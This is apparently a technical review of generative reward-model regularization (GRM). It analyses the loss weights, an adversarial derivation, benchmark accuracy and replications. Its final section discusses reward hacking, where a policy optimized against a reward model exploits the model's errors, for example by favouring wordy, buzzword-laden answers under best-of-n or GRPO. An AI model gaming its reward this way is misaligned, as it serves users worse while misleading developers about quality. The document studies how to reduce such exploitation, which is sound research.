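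The method's developers expect the SFT loss both to preserve the network's ability to generate text and to adapt the network to the kind of text found in preference data. The second mechanism is close to Cobbe and colleagues' explanation for their verifiers, which gained from learning how people write solutions. It could help even if ordinary training didn't make the network forget anything, so a gain from this regularizer could come from either mechanism.

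### How much does the added loss count?

The regularizer's weight α is only 0.01, but it multiplies a large number. A chosen response of 200 tokens with a loss of 1 nat per token has a log-probability of −200. With β = 0.1, β log π is −20 and the regularizer is log(1 + e^20), which is 20 to eight decimal places. At this length the sigmoid makes no practical difference, and the regularizer is effectively β times the summed language-modeling loss. Multiplied by α, it adds 0.2 to the total loss. The effective weight on each token's loss is αβ, or 0.001.

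The sigmoid never matters much. The strength with which the regularizer pushes log π upward is

$$\frac{\beta}{1 + \pi^{\beta}}$$

compared with 1 for the ordinary loss. Since π^β lies between 0 and 1, the factor stays between β/2 and β, and it only comes near β/2 for responses that the network finds almost certain.

When the chosen and rejected responses have equal scores, the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.69, so the regularizer's 0.2 is a bit less than a quarter of the total. Once the chosen response leads by 2 points, the Bradley–Terry loss is down to 0.13 and the regularizer is the larger term. But training can't remove most of the 0.2, because no model can predict every word of a response. The regularizer's effect therefore depends on how much its loss would rise if reward training damaged the network's text predictions. If the loss per token doubled to 2 nats, the total would go up by 0.2,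 about as much as the reward loss would fall if the chosen response went from a tie to a half-point lead. That penalty seems large enough to discourage serious forgetting while still letting the model learn preferences.

The contribution also grows with length. A 600-token response at the same loss per token adds 0.6, so long responses have more influence on how the network changes. Yang and colleagues found that α = 0.001 worked better with the linear reward head, and at that value each contribution is a tenth as large.

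An experiment with the plain SFT loss, without β or the sigmoid, fits this calculation. The plain loss did about as well as the default when its α was 0.001, which equals the default's αβ, and mostly worse when its α was 0.005.

The analysis above is based on a literal reading of the formula, in which log π is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. Many programs average over tokens instead. In the example, log π would then be −1, the regularizer would add only about 0.007 to the total, and the effective weight on each token would be roughly 380 times smaller. It is unclear from the experiment with the plain loss whether Yang and colleagues summed or averaged, because under averaging the matching α would be about 0.0005, not far from the 0.001 that worked. Anyone reusing the default α needs to know whether the training code sums or averages.

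If the log-probabilities are sums, GRM's effective weight is much smaller than the weights used in earlier work. In Anthropic's preference model pretraining, the language-modeling loss had a weight of 1, about a thousand times GRM's for a summed loss. Cheng and colleagues' smallest weight was 0.1. If they also summed, that was a hundred times GRM's weight, which might be why the loss lowered accuracy in their general stage. Yang and colleagues got worse out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy with α at 0.1, an effective weight of 0.01, than with smaller positive values.

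### Training settings and cost

Most of the experiments start from gemma-2B-it or Mistral-7B-Instruct, two language models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and train on up to 400,000 pairs from the public Unified-Feedback collection. A larger run starts from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| | 2B and 7B models | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | LoRA corrections | All |
| Passes over the data | 2 | 1 |
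| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000002 |
| Pairs per batch | 16 | 512 |
| Longest input | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and learns a compact set of corrections to them. This restricts how the network can change, so LoRA is itself a kind of regularizer. The experiments with 2B and 7B models therefore measure the benefit of adding the language-modeling loss to LoRA, which might be larger or smaller if all the weights were trained.

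Training a 2B reward model on 40,000 pairs took about 30 GPU-hours on Nvidia A6000 cards, and a 7B model took about 94. Yang and colleagues don't break these figures down by loss. The SFT regularizer should add little computation, because the network already has to process the chosen response to score it, and only the language head's calculation is extra. The DPO regularizer needs the language head's predictions for both responses as well as the reference model's. A developer could save memory by computing the reference model's probabilities once before training. With either regularizer, GRM takes less compute than an ensemble, the main competing method in these experiments, for which Yang and colleagues trained three reward models and combined their scores.

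### Deriving the losses from an adversary

Yang and colleagues have a second argument for their regularizers, separate from feature distortion. It starts from the worry that a policy will find and exploit the reward model's errors. Suppose that for any reward model r, an adversary picks the policy π with the highest average score, less the usual KL penalty:

$$J(r,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

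The symbol E stands for an average, here over the policy's responses and over prompts. The reward model then trains to minimize

$$L_{\text{reward}}(r) + \gamma \max_{\pi} J(r,\pi)$$

with γ > 0. The first part fits the comparisons. The second part penalizes the reward model for any high score that an optimizer could reach, so among reward models that fit the data equally well, the objective favors the one that offers an optimizer least. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this pessimism.

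Liu and colleagues had already used a version of this objective to improve DPO, as had Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, a paper from the same month. Both groups trained the language model that writes the responses, while Yang and colleagues applied the objective to a reward model.

The maximum over policies looks impossible to compute, but it has a closed form. The adversary's best choice is

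$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

This policy starts from the reference model's probabilities, raises those of high-scoring responses, and divides by Z so that everything adds up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

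The score minus its share of the KL penalty is therefore β log Z(x), the same for every response to a given prompt. So the most that the adversary can achieve is the average of β log Z(x) over prompts. (Yang and colleagues, like Cen and colleagues, leave out the β in front of log Z in this line, while Liu and colleagues include it. The omission doesn't affect the final result.)

Z is still a sum over every possible response. To get rid of it, Cen and colleagues assume a fixed calibration policy, π_cal, whose responses have an average score of zero. Averaging both sides of the last equation over that policy's responses turns the left side into zero, which leaves

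$$\max_{\pi} J(r,\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The reference model is frozen, so its term is constant and does not affect training. If the calibration policy is the one that produces the chosen responses in the dataset, the remaining term is −β log π*(y_c | x), averaged over the data. This is β times an ordinary SFT loss on the policy π*, so the SFT loss has weight γβ in the objective.

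A toy example from Liu and colleagues, extended here to scores, helps show the purpose of this term. It has no prompt and only three possible responses, a, b and c, with reference probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. In truth a is the best and c the worst, but the data contain only one comparison, in which a beats b. If a reward model scores a at 0 and b at −3, its Bradley–Terry loss is 0.05, whatever score it gives c.

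| Score of c | Probability of a under π* | Probability of c under π* | Adversary's best result | SFT loss on a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 81% | 0.91 | 1.71 |
| −3 | 94% | 1% | −0.74 | 0.06 |

These figures use β = 1. When c scores 3, the adversary gets a policy that mostly produces the worst response. The reward loss doesn't prevent this because no comparison involves c. The SFT loss is 1.65 lower when c scores −3 than when it scores 3, and the adversary's result falls by the same amount. Raising π*(a) pushes down the scores of the responses that compete with a, including those that never appear in the data.

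To derive the DPO regularizer, Yang and colleagues split L_reward into two parts with weights 1 − α and α, then replace each score in the second part with its expression in terms of π*. Z cancels in the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, which gives the DPO loss on π*. With α = 1 and a suitable γ, the complete objective is a DPO loss plus an SFT loss on a single language model, which both Liu and colleagues and Cen and colleagues had already proposed.

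### When does the calibration condition hold?

For any one reward model, a developer can easily meet the requirement that chosen responses average zero by subtracting their average score from every score. Shifting all scores by the same constant changes neither the Bradley–Terry loss nor π*.

The condition has to hold throughout training, though. Lowering every score by 100 doesn't change the reward loss but lowers the adversary's result by 100, so without the condition a reward model could keep reducing the objective forever without learning anything. Cen and colleagues prevent this by allowing only reward functions with a zero average. In practice, they don't need to enforce this restriction, because they train a policy directly and every policy corresponds to some reward function in the restricted set.

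Yang and colleagues instead state the condition as a property of the calibration policy. That is hard to satisfy as written, because the scores change at every training step while the chosen responses stay the same, and the Bradley–Terry loss does not keep the average score at zero. Re-centering the scores fixes the derivation. Liu and colleagues avoid the issue by subtracting a baseline policy's average score inside the objective, so any constant added to the scores cancels, and they reach the same SFT loss.

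The theory permits an SFT loss on the chosen responses but doesn't show that they are the best text to use. Cen and colleagues call them a "heuristic choice" for the calibration policy. The algebra would work equally well with the reference model's own responses, which would penalize drift from the reference model. Liu and colleagues require only that the data cover the baseline policy.

### Does the derivation apply to GRM?

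In the derivation, π* is a formula that takes the scores as input, not a separate model. GRM replaces it with the language head, which has its own weights, so the reward and the policy are linked only through the network that produces their hidden states. Most of what the derivation established no longer holds after this replacement. Yang and colleagues say that they "relax the relationship" between the reward and the policy, and they offer the mathematics as motivation.

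The toy example shows why. Under the adversarial objective, a reward model that scores c at 3 has a high SFT loss on a, which training reduces by lowering c's score. In GRM, the language head could assign 94% probability to a and 1% to c while the reward head still scored c at 3. Both losses would be low, and an optimizer would still find c. The SFT loss sends no gradient to the reward head, so it can affect c's score only by changing the hidden states.

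The language-modeling loss affects the reward head's input less directly than the phrase "shared hidden states" suggests. Reward heads normally read the hidden state of the last token. A language head uses each hidden state to predict the next token, and no token follows the last one. The loss therefore trains the earlier hidden states directly and affects the last one only because the same layers compute all of them. This may well be enough to keep useful features in the network, but that explanation is the feature-distortion argument again and doesn't involve the adversary.

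The derivation does not justify the DPO regularizer. If π* follows from the scores, the DPO loss on π* equals the reward loss, so taking a weighted average of the two has no regularizing effect. The DPO loss differs from the reward loss only when the language head replaces π*. Yang and colleagues suggest that the SFT regularizer may work better than the DPO one because it comes from the adversarial term, while the DPO loss comes from the reward loss. That's possible, but in GRM neither regularizer acts on the scores as the derivation describes. A simpler explanation is that the SFT loss trains the network to predict good text, while the DPO loss only trains it to separate two texts.

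The guarantees that Liu and colleagues and Cen and colleagues proved don't extend to GRM, because they apply to a policy trained on the combined objective, not to a reward model that is later optimized against with best-of-n sampling or PPO. The proofs also require strong assumptions. Cen and colleagues assume that the reward is a linear function of fixed features. Liu and colleagues allow more general rewards, but they assume that the data cover the policy to be matched and that the set of possible reward functions satisfies a condition similar to convexity, which a neural network of fixed size may not meet.

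Liu and colleagues' bound is also very loose. It limits how far the trained policy can fall short of a comparison policy in true reward, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N comparisons. But it contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the highest possible reward. With R = 5 and a million comparisons, the bound at 95% confidence is above 20, although the shortfall can't be more than 5. The theorem shows that the method improves with data in principle, but it guarantees nothing useful for a dataset of realistic size.

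Yang and colleagues did consider a version that stays closer to the theory. Writing π* back in terms of the scores gives an objective with no language head at all:

$$L_{\text{reward}} - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[r(x,y_c)] + \gamma\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\log Z(x)]$$

This is the adversarial objective itself, but Z is hard to estimate from a sample of the reference model's responses. With β = 0.1, a response that scores 1 point higher than another counts e^10, or about 22,000, times as much, so a few rare responses would dominate the estimate. Yang and colleagues therefore dropped the last term. They also replaced −r(x, y_c) with −log σ(r(x, y_c)) to keep the remaining term from overwhelming the reward loss. The resulting model was hardly more accurate than an ordinary reward model, and they conclude that GRM is the more effective approach.

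It is the more effective of the two, but the experiment provides very little evidence about the adversarial objective. The experiment omits log Z, the term that penalizes high scores for responses outside the data. The remaining term rewards high scores for chosen responses, and a reward model can satisfy it by raising every score by the same amount, which doesn't change any rankings.

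## Does the added loss make reward models more accurate on unfamiliar data?

In most of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the SFT regularizer made reward models more accurate on unfamiliar data, and it helped most when preference pairs were scarce. But they report one number per method without error bars, and some of the largest gains come from comparisons that changed the reward head as well as the loss. A year later, in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found GRM less accurate than an ordinary reward model at every weight they tried.

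### Test data and competing methods

Yang and colleagues trained each reward model on either 400,000 or 40,000 preference pairs from Unified-Feedback. They measured in-distribution accuracy on 8,000 held-out pairs from the same collection and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on three other sets. HHH-Alignment has a little over 200 comparisons, which Anthropic researchers wrote in 2021 to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. MT-Bench contains people's choices between chatbots' answers to 80 questions. RewardBench, which Nathan Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, has about 3,000 pairs in four groups: Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning (math and code). The overall RewardBench scores below are unweighted averages of the four group scores.

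GRM's competitors were an ordinary reward model and several attempts to improve on it. Two of these change the Bradley–Terry loss. With Δ for the chosen score minus the rejected score, the margin loss is

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

where m comes from the ratings that Unified-Feedback supplies for the two responses, so a bigger gap in ratings calls for a bigger gap in scores. Label smoothing treats every human label as only 90% reliable:

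$$L_{\text{smooth}} = -0.9 \log \sigma(\Delta) - 0.1 \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

The second term grows with Δ, which discourages extreme confidence. For the ensemble, Yang and colleagues averaged the scores of three ordinary reward models with different random seeds. They also trained a head on a frozen network to test how well the pretrained hidden states work without fine-tuning.

Yang and colleagues trained for two passes over the data. The loss on validation pairs leveled off during the second pass and didn't improve when they tried a third, so the ordinary reward model probably didn't do worse because of too little training.

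### Results on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench

These are the accuracies, in percent, for models built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma:

| Reward model | Held-out (400K) | HHH (400K) | MT-Bench (400K) | Held-out (40K) | HHH (40K) | MT-Bench (40K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Margin | 72.0 | 75.0 | 72.6 | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 |
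| Label smoothing | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| Ensemble | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| GRM, SFT regularizer | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

With 400,000 training pairs, GRM raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 73.4% to 79.8%, on MT-Bench by 2.2 points, and on the held-out pairs by 1.1 points. With 40,000 pairs, it raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 70.3% to 78.7%, on MT-Bench by 3.9 points, and on the held-out pairs by 2.7 points. GRM therefore helped more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, as its developers had predicted.

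GRM trained on 40,000 pairs was also more accurate on both unfamiliar sets than the ordinary reward model trained on 400,000. It was slightly less accurate on the held-out pairs, at 71.5% compared with 72.1%. The saving in labels may be the paper's most attractive result for developers who have to pay for them.

The HHH-Alignment figures are imprecise because the test set is small. A gain of 6.4 points is about 14 pairs, and a single accuracy figure has a standard error of about 3 points. The difference between two models probably has a slightly smaller standard error because both were tested on the same pairs, so a gain of 6 to 8 points is unlikely to be sampling noise alone. GRM's 3-point lead over the ensemble with 400,000 training pairs could easily be noise, and the ensemble was slightly ahead of GRM on MT-Bench at that training size.

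These comparisons don't isolate the added loss, either, because GRM had a two-layer head and its competitors had linear ones. The tables don't include an ordinary reward model with the two-layer head, which would have shown how much the head contributes. When Yang and colleagues added a third layer to the head, GRM's scores rose slightly on MT-Bench and RewardBench and fell on HHH-Alignment. That suggests the head's design has only small, inconsistent effects, although going from one layer to two might matter more than going from two to three.

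### Results on RewardBench

On RewardBench, Yang and colleagues also tested GRM with a linear head, like that of the ordinary reward model.

| Base model and training pairs | Ordinary | Margin | Label smoothing | Ensemble | GRM, linear head | GRM, default head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, 400K | 68.2 | 70.2 | 70.6 | 71.0 | 71.5 | 70.8 |
| 2B, 40K | 64.5 | 66.1 | 61.1 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 66.8 |
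| 7B, 400K | 76.3 | 74.5 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 79.5 | 77.6 |
| 7B, 40K | 68.2 | 62.8 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 78.3 | 78.4 |

GRM with a linear head scored higher than the ordinary reward model in every comparison. For the 7B models, its lead was 3.2 points with 400,000 training pairs and 10.1 points with 40,000. When Yang and colleagues cut the data to the smaller set, GRM's score fell by 1.2 points and the ordinary model's by 8.1.

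The evidence that the added loss helps is weakest for the 2B model trained on 400,000 pairs. GRM scored 71.5 with a linear head and 70.8 with the default one, compared with 71.0 for the ensemble and 70.6 for label smoothing. With a small model and plenty of data, methods unrelated to text prediction did about as well. Label smoothing needs no extra compute, although the ensemble takes three training runs.

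Most of the linear GRM's gain in the other three rows comes from the Reasoning group. For the 7B model with 400,000 pairs, the Reasoning score rose from 69.5 to 79.2, which accounts for three-quarters of the improvement in the average, while the Safety score fell slightly. With 40,000 pairs, the Reasoning score rose from 57.9 to 82.5. These gains may mean that the added loss preserves what pretraining taught the network about code and mathematics.

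But label smoothing produced nearly the same jump without predicting any text. With 40,000 pairs, it raised the 7B model's Reasoning score to 79.7, while the margin loss lowered it to 43.6, which is worse than guessing. In the 2B model with 400,000 pairs, label smoothing reached 77.4 on Reasoning and the linear GRM only 69.3. Because the Reasoning score can differ by 36 points between minor variants of the same training, it is weak evidence for any particular explanation.

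The label-smoothing results may only reflect noise. The formula that Yang and colleagues print for this loss has σ(Δ) in both terms, where the second should have σ(−Δ), and one of its signs is also wrong. As printed, it simplifies to 0.8 times the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The formula is presumably a misprint, but if their code matched it, the "label smoothing" models were effectively ordinary reward models, because the optimizer they used is almost insensitive to the overall scale of a loss. The gap between 57.9 and 79.7 on Reasoning would then come from chance differences between runs.

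### Would the gains survive a second run?

Repeated runs would show how much of this is chance. Yang and colleagues trained the ordinary reward model three times for the ensemble, so they could have roughly estimated the spread between runs, but they report only the ensemble's combined score.

The closest thing to a replication is in a paper by Zhang and colleagues, who introduce a competing method and compare it with GRM. They credit the RewardBench scores for the older methods to Yang and colleagues, and most of the numbers match. Others differ too much to be copies and look like results from new runs. For the 7B model with 40,000 pairs, they list 68.5 for the ordinary reward model and 76.2 for GRM with a linear head, a gain of 7.7 points compared with 10.1 in the original results.

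For the 2B model with 40,000 pairs, they report a GRM accuracy of 75.1% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 78.7% in Yang and colleagues' paper. Both papers report 70.3% for the ordinary model, so the gain is 4.8 points rather than 8.4. On MT-Bench and the held-out pairs, the two papers' GRM figures differ by only 0.2 points. If these really are new runs, they support the direction of the effect and indicate that it is roughly half to three-quarters as large as Yang and colleagues found.

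The two papers' results for the ordinary 2B model trained on 40,000 pairs also give an idea of how noisy the group scores are. Safety is 59.9 in one paper and 66.2 in the other, while Reasoning is 64.8 and 58.4. These differences happen to cancel, so the RewardBench averages are close, at 64.5 and 64.2. With this much variation, a change of 2 or 3 points in the average could be chance, but chance is unlikely to produce a change of 8 or 10.

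The evidence for a gain is strong at 40,000 pairs and moderate at 400,000. With 400,000 pairs, the linear GRM gained 3.3 points with the 2B model and 3.2 with the 7B model. Neither gain would be convincing alone, but they are consistent with each other and with the results on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

### The 8-billion-parameter model

Yang and colleagues trained their largest GRM, built on Llama 3 8B Instruct, on preference_700K, a bigger public dataset. They compared it with FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, which Hanze Dong, Wei Xiong and colleagues had trained from the same base model on the same data without the text-generation loss. GRM scored 87.0 on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for FsfairX and 85.9 and 85.1 for two versions of GPT-4 acting as judges.

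| RewardBench group | FsfairX | GRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 98.6 |
| Chat-Hard | 65.1 | 67.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 89.4 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 92.3 |

The two models share a base model and dataset, which makes this a better comparison than most between released reward models. Their training recipes may also have been similar. Xiong, Dong and Yang (2024) published a recipe for training reward models in March, a few months before the GRM paper, and Yang appears to be the GRM paper's first author. But a different group trained the comparison model, and the GRM paper doesn't list that model's learning rate, batch size or input length next to its own. Running the GRM code with α set to 0 would have removed the doubt about whether these settings differed.

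A difference of 2.3 points could also come from changes in how people run the benchmark. Starling-RM-34B, another public reward model, scores 84.0 in one of Yang and colleagues' tables and 82.7 in another. According to Hugging Face's *GRM Llama3 8B rewardmodel ft*, users should switch off quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, because it lowers the RewardBench score.

The 8B model, with all its weights trained, gained about as much as the smaller models did with LoRA, which suggests that the gains don't depend on LoRA. Yang and colleagues lacked the computing power to test models above 10 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the gain would hold for much larger ones.

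### Released models and newer benchmarks

RewardBench has become less reliable since 2024. Even the leading reward models score much lower on its harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), and have particular trouble with math, factuality and following precise instructions. The developers of *RewardBench 2* trained their own reward models and compared them with outside ones. Scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for the outside models than for their own. They take this as a possible sign of "metric capture", meaning that people who build reward models have come to optimize for the first version. This matters more for rankings of released models than for Yang and colleagues' controlled comparisons, where every method had the same data.

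Zhang and colleagues tested several released GRM models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates substance from style. In its Easy pairs, the better response is also longer and more detailed. In the Normal pairs, both responses have the same style. In the Hard pairs, the better response is concise and the worse one is detailed. A reward model that favors detail would do well on Easy pairs and badly on Hard ones.

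| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench average | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8B | 93.1 | 70.1 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| URM, 8B | 92.9 | 70.0 | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 |
| Nemotron, 340B | 92.0 | 69.5 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| GRM, 3B, further tuned | 90.9 | 69.3 | 89.9 | 74.0 | 44.0 |
| GRM, 8B, SFT regularizer | 87.0 | 68.2 | 83.5 | 72.7 | 48.6 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.4 | 67.8 | 82.5 | 70.8 | 50.1 |

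The 8B GRM does fairly well on RM-Bench. It trails Skywork's reward model by 1.9 points there, compared with 6.1 on RewardBench, and it moves ahead of ArmoRM. But these models differ in base model and data as well as loss, and the list doesn't include a comparable model trained without the text-generation loss, for which FsfairX would have been the obvious choice.

The Hard column is relevant to the 2021 trivial-features hypothesis that predicting text makes a reward model rely less on crude cues such as length. The 8B GRM got 48.6% of the Hard pairs right, slightly worse than guessing. Its score dropped by 35 points between Easy and Hard, compared with 42 for Skywork and 31 for URM, so it still favors detailed responses about as much as they do. The added loss might have reduced this bias, but it clearly didn't remove it.

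Scores that GRM's developers published for later releases suggest that the base model and the data matter more than the added loss. They trained two small GRMs on the same dataset, one from Gemma 2B and one from its successor, Gemma 2 2B. The older model scores 75.3 on RewardBench, according to Hugging Face's *GRM Gemma 2B sftreg*, and the newer one scores 84.7, according to Hugging Face, so changing the base model added 9.4 points. Fine-tuning the 8B GRM further on preference data from Skywork raised its overall score from 87.0 to 91.5 and its Chat-Hard score from 67.8 to 86.2. The overall gain of 4.5 points is about twice the 2.3 points by which the original 8B GRM beat FsfairX.

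These further-tuned models, whose names end in "ft", have the highest GRM scores on leaderboards, but those scores shouldn't count as evidence for the loss. *GRM-gemma2-2B-rewardmodel-ft*, released by Ray2333, the account that publishes the GRM models, is an ordinary classifier in format, with no language head. A version built on Llama 3.1 8B scores 92.6, while Skywork's own reward model, built on the same base model, scores 93.1, so the GRM stage didn't give the further-tuned model an advantage on that benchmark.

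### How large can the weight be?

Yang and colleagues say α affects GRM more than any other hyperparameter. They trained 2B models with different values of α and tested them on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. Out-of-distribution accuracy was higher at the values they tested between 0 and 0.1 than at 0, which removes the added loss, or at 0.1.

Yang and colleagues also report GRM's OOD accuracy on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. They don't mention a separate validation set for choosing the added loss's weight, so the main results may be slightly optimistic. The bias is probably small, because they say that every suitable value between 0 and 0.1 did better than the extremes, and they kept the same default for the 7B models.

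Their results with the plain SFT loss give a better idea of how quickly things go wrong:

| HHH-Alignment accuracy (%) | 400K pairs | 40K pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 73.4 | 70.3 |
| GRM, default loss, α = 0.01 | 79.8 | 78.7 |
| GRM, plain loss, α = 0.001 | 80.2 | 80.7 |
| GRM, plain loss, α = 0.005 | 77.6 | 72.4 |

With 40,000 pairs, raising the weight fivefold to 0.005 reduced the gain on HHH-Alignment from 10.4 points to 2.1. On MT-Bench, the larger weight scored 0.8 points higher, so some of the change on HHH-Alignment is probably noise. Even at 0.005, GRM beat the ordinary reward model on every set. But a developer who copies the default weight into code that computes the loss differently could easily end up with an effective weight five times too large.

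### The instability test

Zhang and colleagues argue that predicting the next token and scoring responses are conflicting objectives, so GRM should train unreliably. To test this, they trained reward models on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, with weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 on the text-prediction loss, and measured each on RewardBench. GRM's scores ranged from about 45, which is worse than guessing, to about 65, and were below the ordinary reward model's at every weight. Their own method, which replaces the language head with heads that predict ratings of attributes such as correctness, beat its baselines for most of the same weights.

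"Instability" is a slightly misleading word for this. The test varied the weight, so it shows that GRM is sensitive to the weight. Testing whether training is unstable at a given weight would require repeating the run with different seeds, and the paper doesn't report any such runs.

Comparing this test with Yang and colleagues' ablation requires inferring the loss formula, because the appendix that describes the test doesn't state it. Zhang and colleagues most likely minimized the reward loss plus w times the regularizer, where w is the weight they list. The weights can't be values of α in GRM's own loss, because that loss multiplies the reward loss by 1 − α. Setting α = 1 would remove the reward loss, and α = 10 would train the model to prefer rejected responses.

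The paper is less clear about which form of the regularizer it used. The appendix calls it "next-token prediction regularization", which sounds like the plain SFT loss. Elsewhere, the paper reports strictly following Yang and colleagues' implementation, with β = 0.1, which suggests GRM's version with the sigmoid. It also doesn't state whether the loss was summed or averaged over tokens.

The two papers can be compared by the effective weight on each token's loss relative to the reward loss. The table assumes that Yang and colleagues summed the loss over tokens and that responses have 200 tokens.

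| Experiment | Reported weight | Effective weight per token | Result against the ordinary reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, default loss | 0.01 | 0.001 | Better |
| Yang and colleagues, plain loss | 0.005 | 0.005 | Better, but by less |
| Yang and colleagues, default loss | 0.1 | 0.011 | Little or no benefit |
| Zhang and colleagues, if GRM's loss | 0.01 to 10 | 0.001 to 1 | Worse |
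| Zhang and colleagues, if plain and summed | 0.01 to 10 | 0.01 to 10 | Worse |
| Zhang and colleagues, if plain and averaged | 0.01 to 10 | 0.00005 to 0.05 | Worse |

If Zhang and colleagues used the plain loss and summed it over tokens, the papers don't conflict. Their smallest weight would be ten times GRM's default and about equal to the α = 0.1 that Yang and colleagues had already found too large. The other three weights would be 100 to 10,000 times the default, far above any value anyone has recommended. On a 200-token response with a loss of 1 nat per token, even the smallest weight would add 2 to the total loss, about three times the reward loss at the start of training.

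If Zhang and colleagues used GRM's own loss, their smallest weight was the recommended default, and their result at that weight contradicts Yang and colleagues'. It also contradicts their own main tables, where GRM at the default settings with 40,000 pairs scores 66.8 compared with the ordinary reward model's 64.2 for the 2B model, and 75.9 compared with 68.5 for the 7B model. The 2B figure for GRM matches the one Yang and colleagues published, but the 7B figure appears to be Zhang and colleagues' own. It's hard to see how GRM could gain 7 points in one of their experiments and lose to the same kind of baseline in another unless something besides the weight had changed.

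The reward head is one possible explanation. Yang and colleagues recommend a weight of 0.001 for the linear head, but Zhang and colleagues don't mention this lower value when they describe their linear GRM. If they trained it at 0.01, they used ten times the recommended weight.

If the plain loss was averaged, the results would be most damaging to GRM, because a weight of 0.1 would then have about the same effect as the default and should have helped. This is also the least plausible reading, because at the smallest weight the regularizer would have added only about 0.01 to the loss, too little to make a reward model worse than its baseline except by chance. If both groups averaged, the numbers for both would shrink, and Zhang and colleagues' smallest weight on the plain loss would again be well above GRM's default.

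The summed plain loss best fits the results in both papers, although only the training code could confirm it. If that loss was used, then as w grows, the shared network trains almost entirely on predicting text, and only the reward head still learns mainly from preferences. The result should resemble the frozen network, which reached 63.9% on held-out pairs, compared with 68.8% for the ordinary model. That would be underfitting, which can happen even if the two objectives don't conflict at small weights.

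### Do current reward models use the loss?

Leading developers show little sign of having adopted the added loss. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which describes the model that topped RewardBench in October 2024 with a score of 94.1, combines the Bradley–Terry loss with regression on human ratings. The paper attributes this idea to a comparison of the two approaches on matched data, and its summary of the method includes no text-prediction component. The model has 70 billion parameters, so its score can't show how the added loss would compare at equal size.

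*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers normally train reward models as discriminative models, which only score or classify, using labeled preference data alone. The paper proposes training a generative reward model on unlabeled data before fine-tuning it, which is closer to preference model pretraining than to GRM. NVIDIA's documentation page *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL* lists Bradley–Terry reward models as the only kind the training library supports. The reward model in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) has no language head.

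None of this is evidence that the loss fails. Developers may never have tried it, and short descriptions of a model can leave out a small auxiliary term. They might simply prefer a standard classifier because it works with existing software, while GRM needs custom code and a loss weight that takes some care to set. Top leaderboard teams also tend to have plenty of preference data, and Yang and colleagues found the smallest gains when data was plentiful.

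## Does it make reward models harder to exploit?

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, GRM was much harder to exploit than an ordinary reward model. Optimizing a policy against GRM kept improving its responses, while optimizing against ordinary reward models eventually stopped improving them or made them worse. But GRM did less well in similar tests that Zhang and colleagues ran a year later, and in one of them it seems to have done worse than an ordinary reward model.

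### Why accuracy isn't enough

Optimization favors the responses that a reward model scores highest, so a rare but large error can do more damage than many small ones.

Suppose 1% of a policy's responses to each prompt are bad but get far too high a score from the reward model. Only about 2% of random pairs contain such a response, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most 2 points. But best-of-n sampling selects a bad response whenever the samples include at least one of them. That happens on 15% of prompts with 16 samples and on 98% with 405 samples.

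In reinforcement learning, a single error can also distort how the policy learns from other responses. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, give an example with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and converts each score r into an "advantage",

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{s}$$

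where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. In the example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip, and the policy writes four responses. The reward model gives 8 points to a concise, useful answer and 20 to a wordy one full of bold text and buzzwords. The mean is 9, so the wordy answer gets an advantage of +1.66 and the useful one gets −0.15. Training then discourages the useful answer, even though the reward model had scored it well above the remaining two, which averaged 4.

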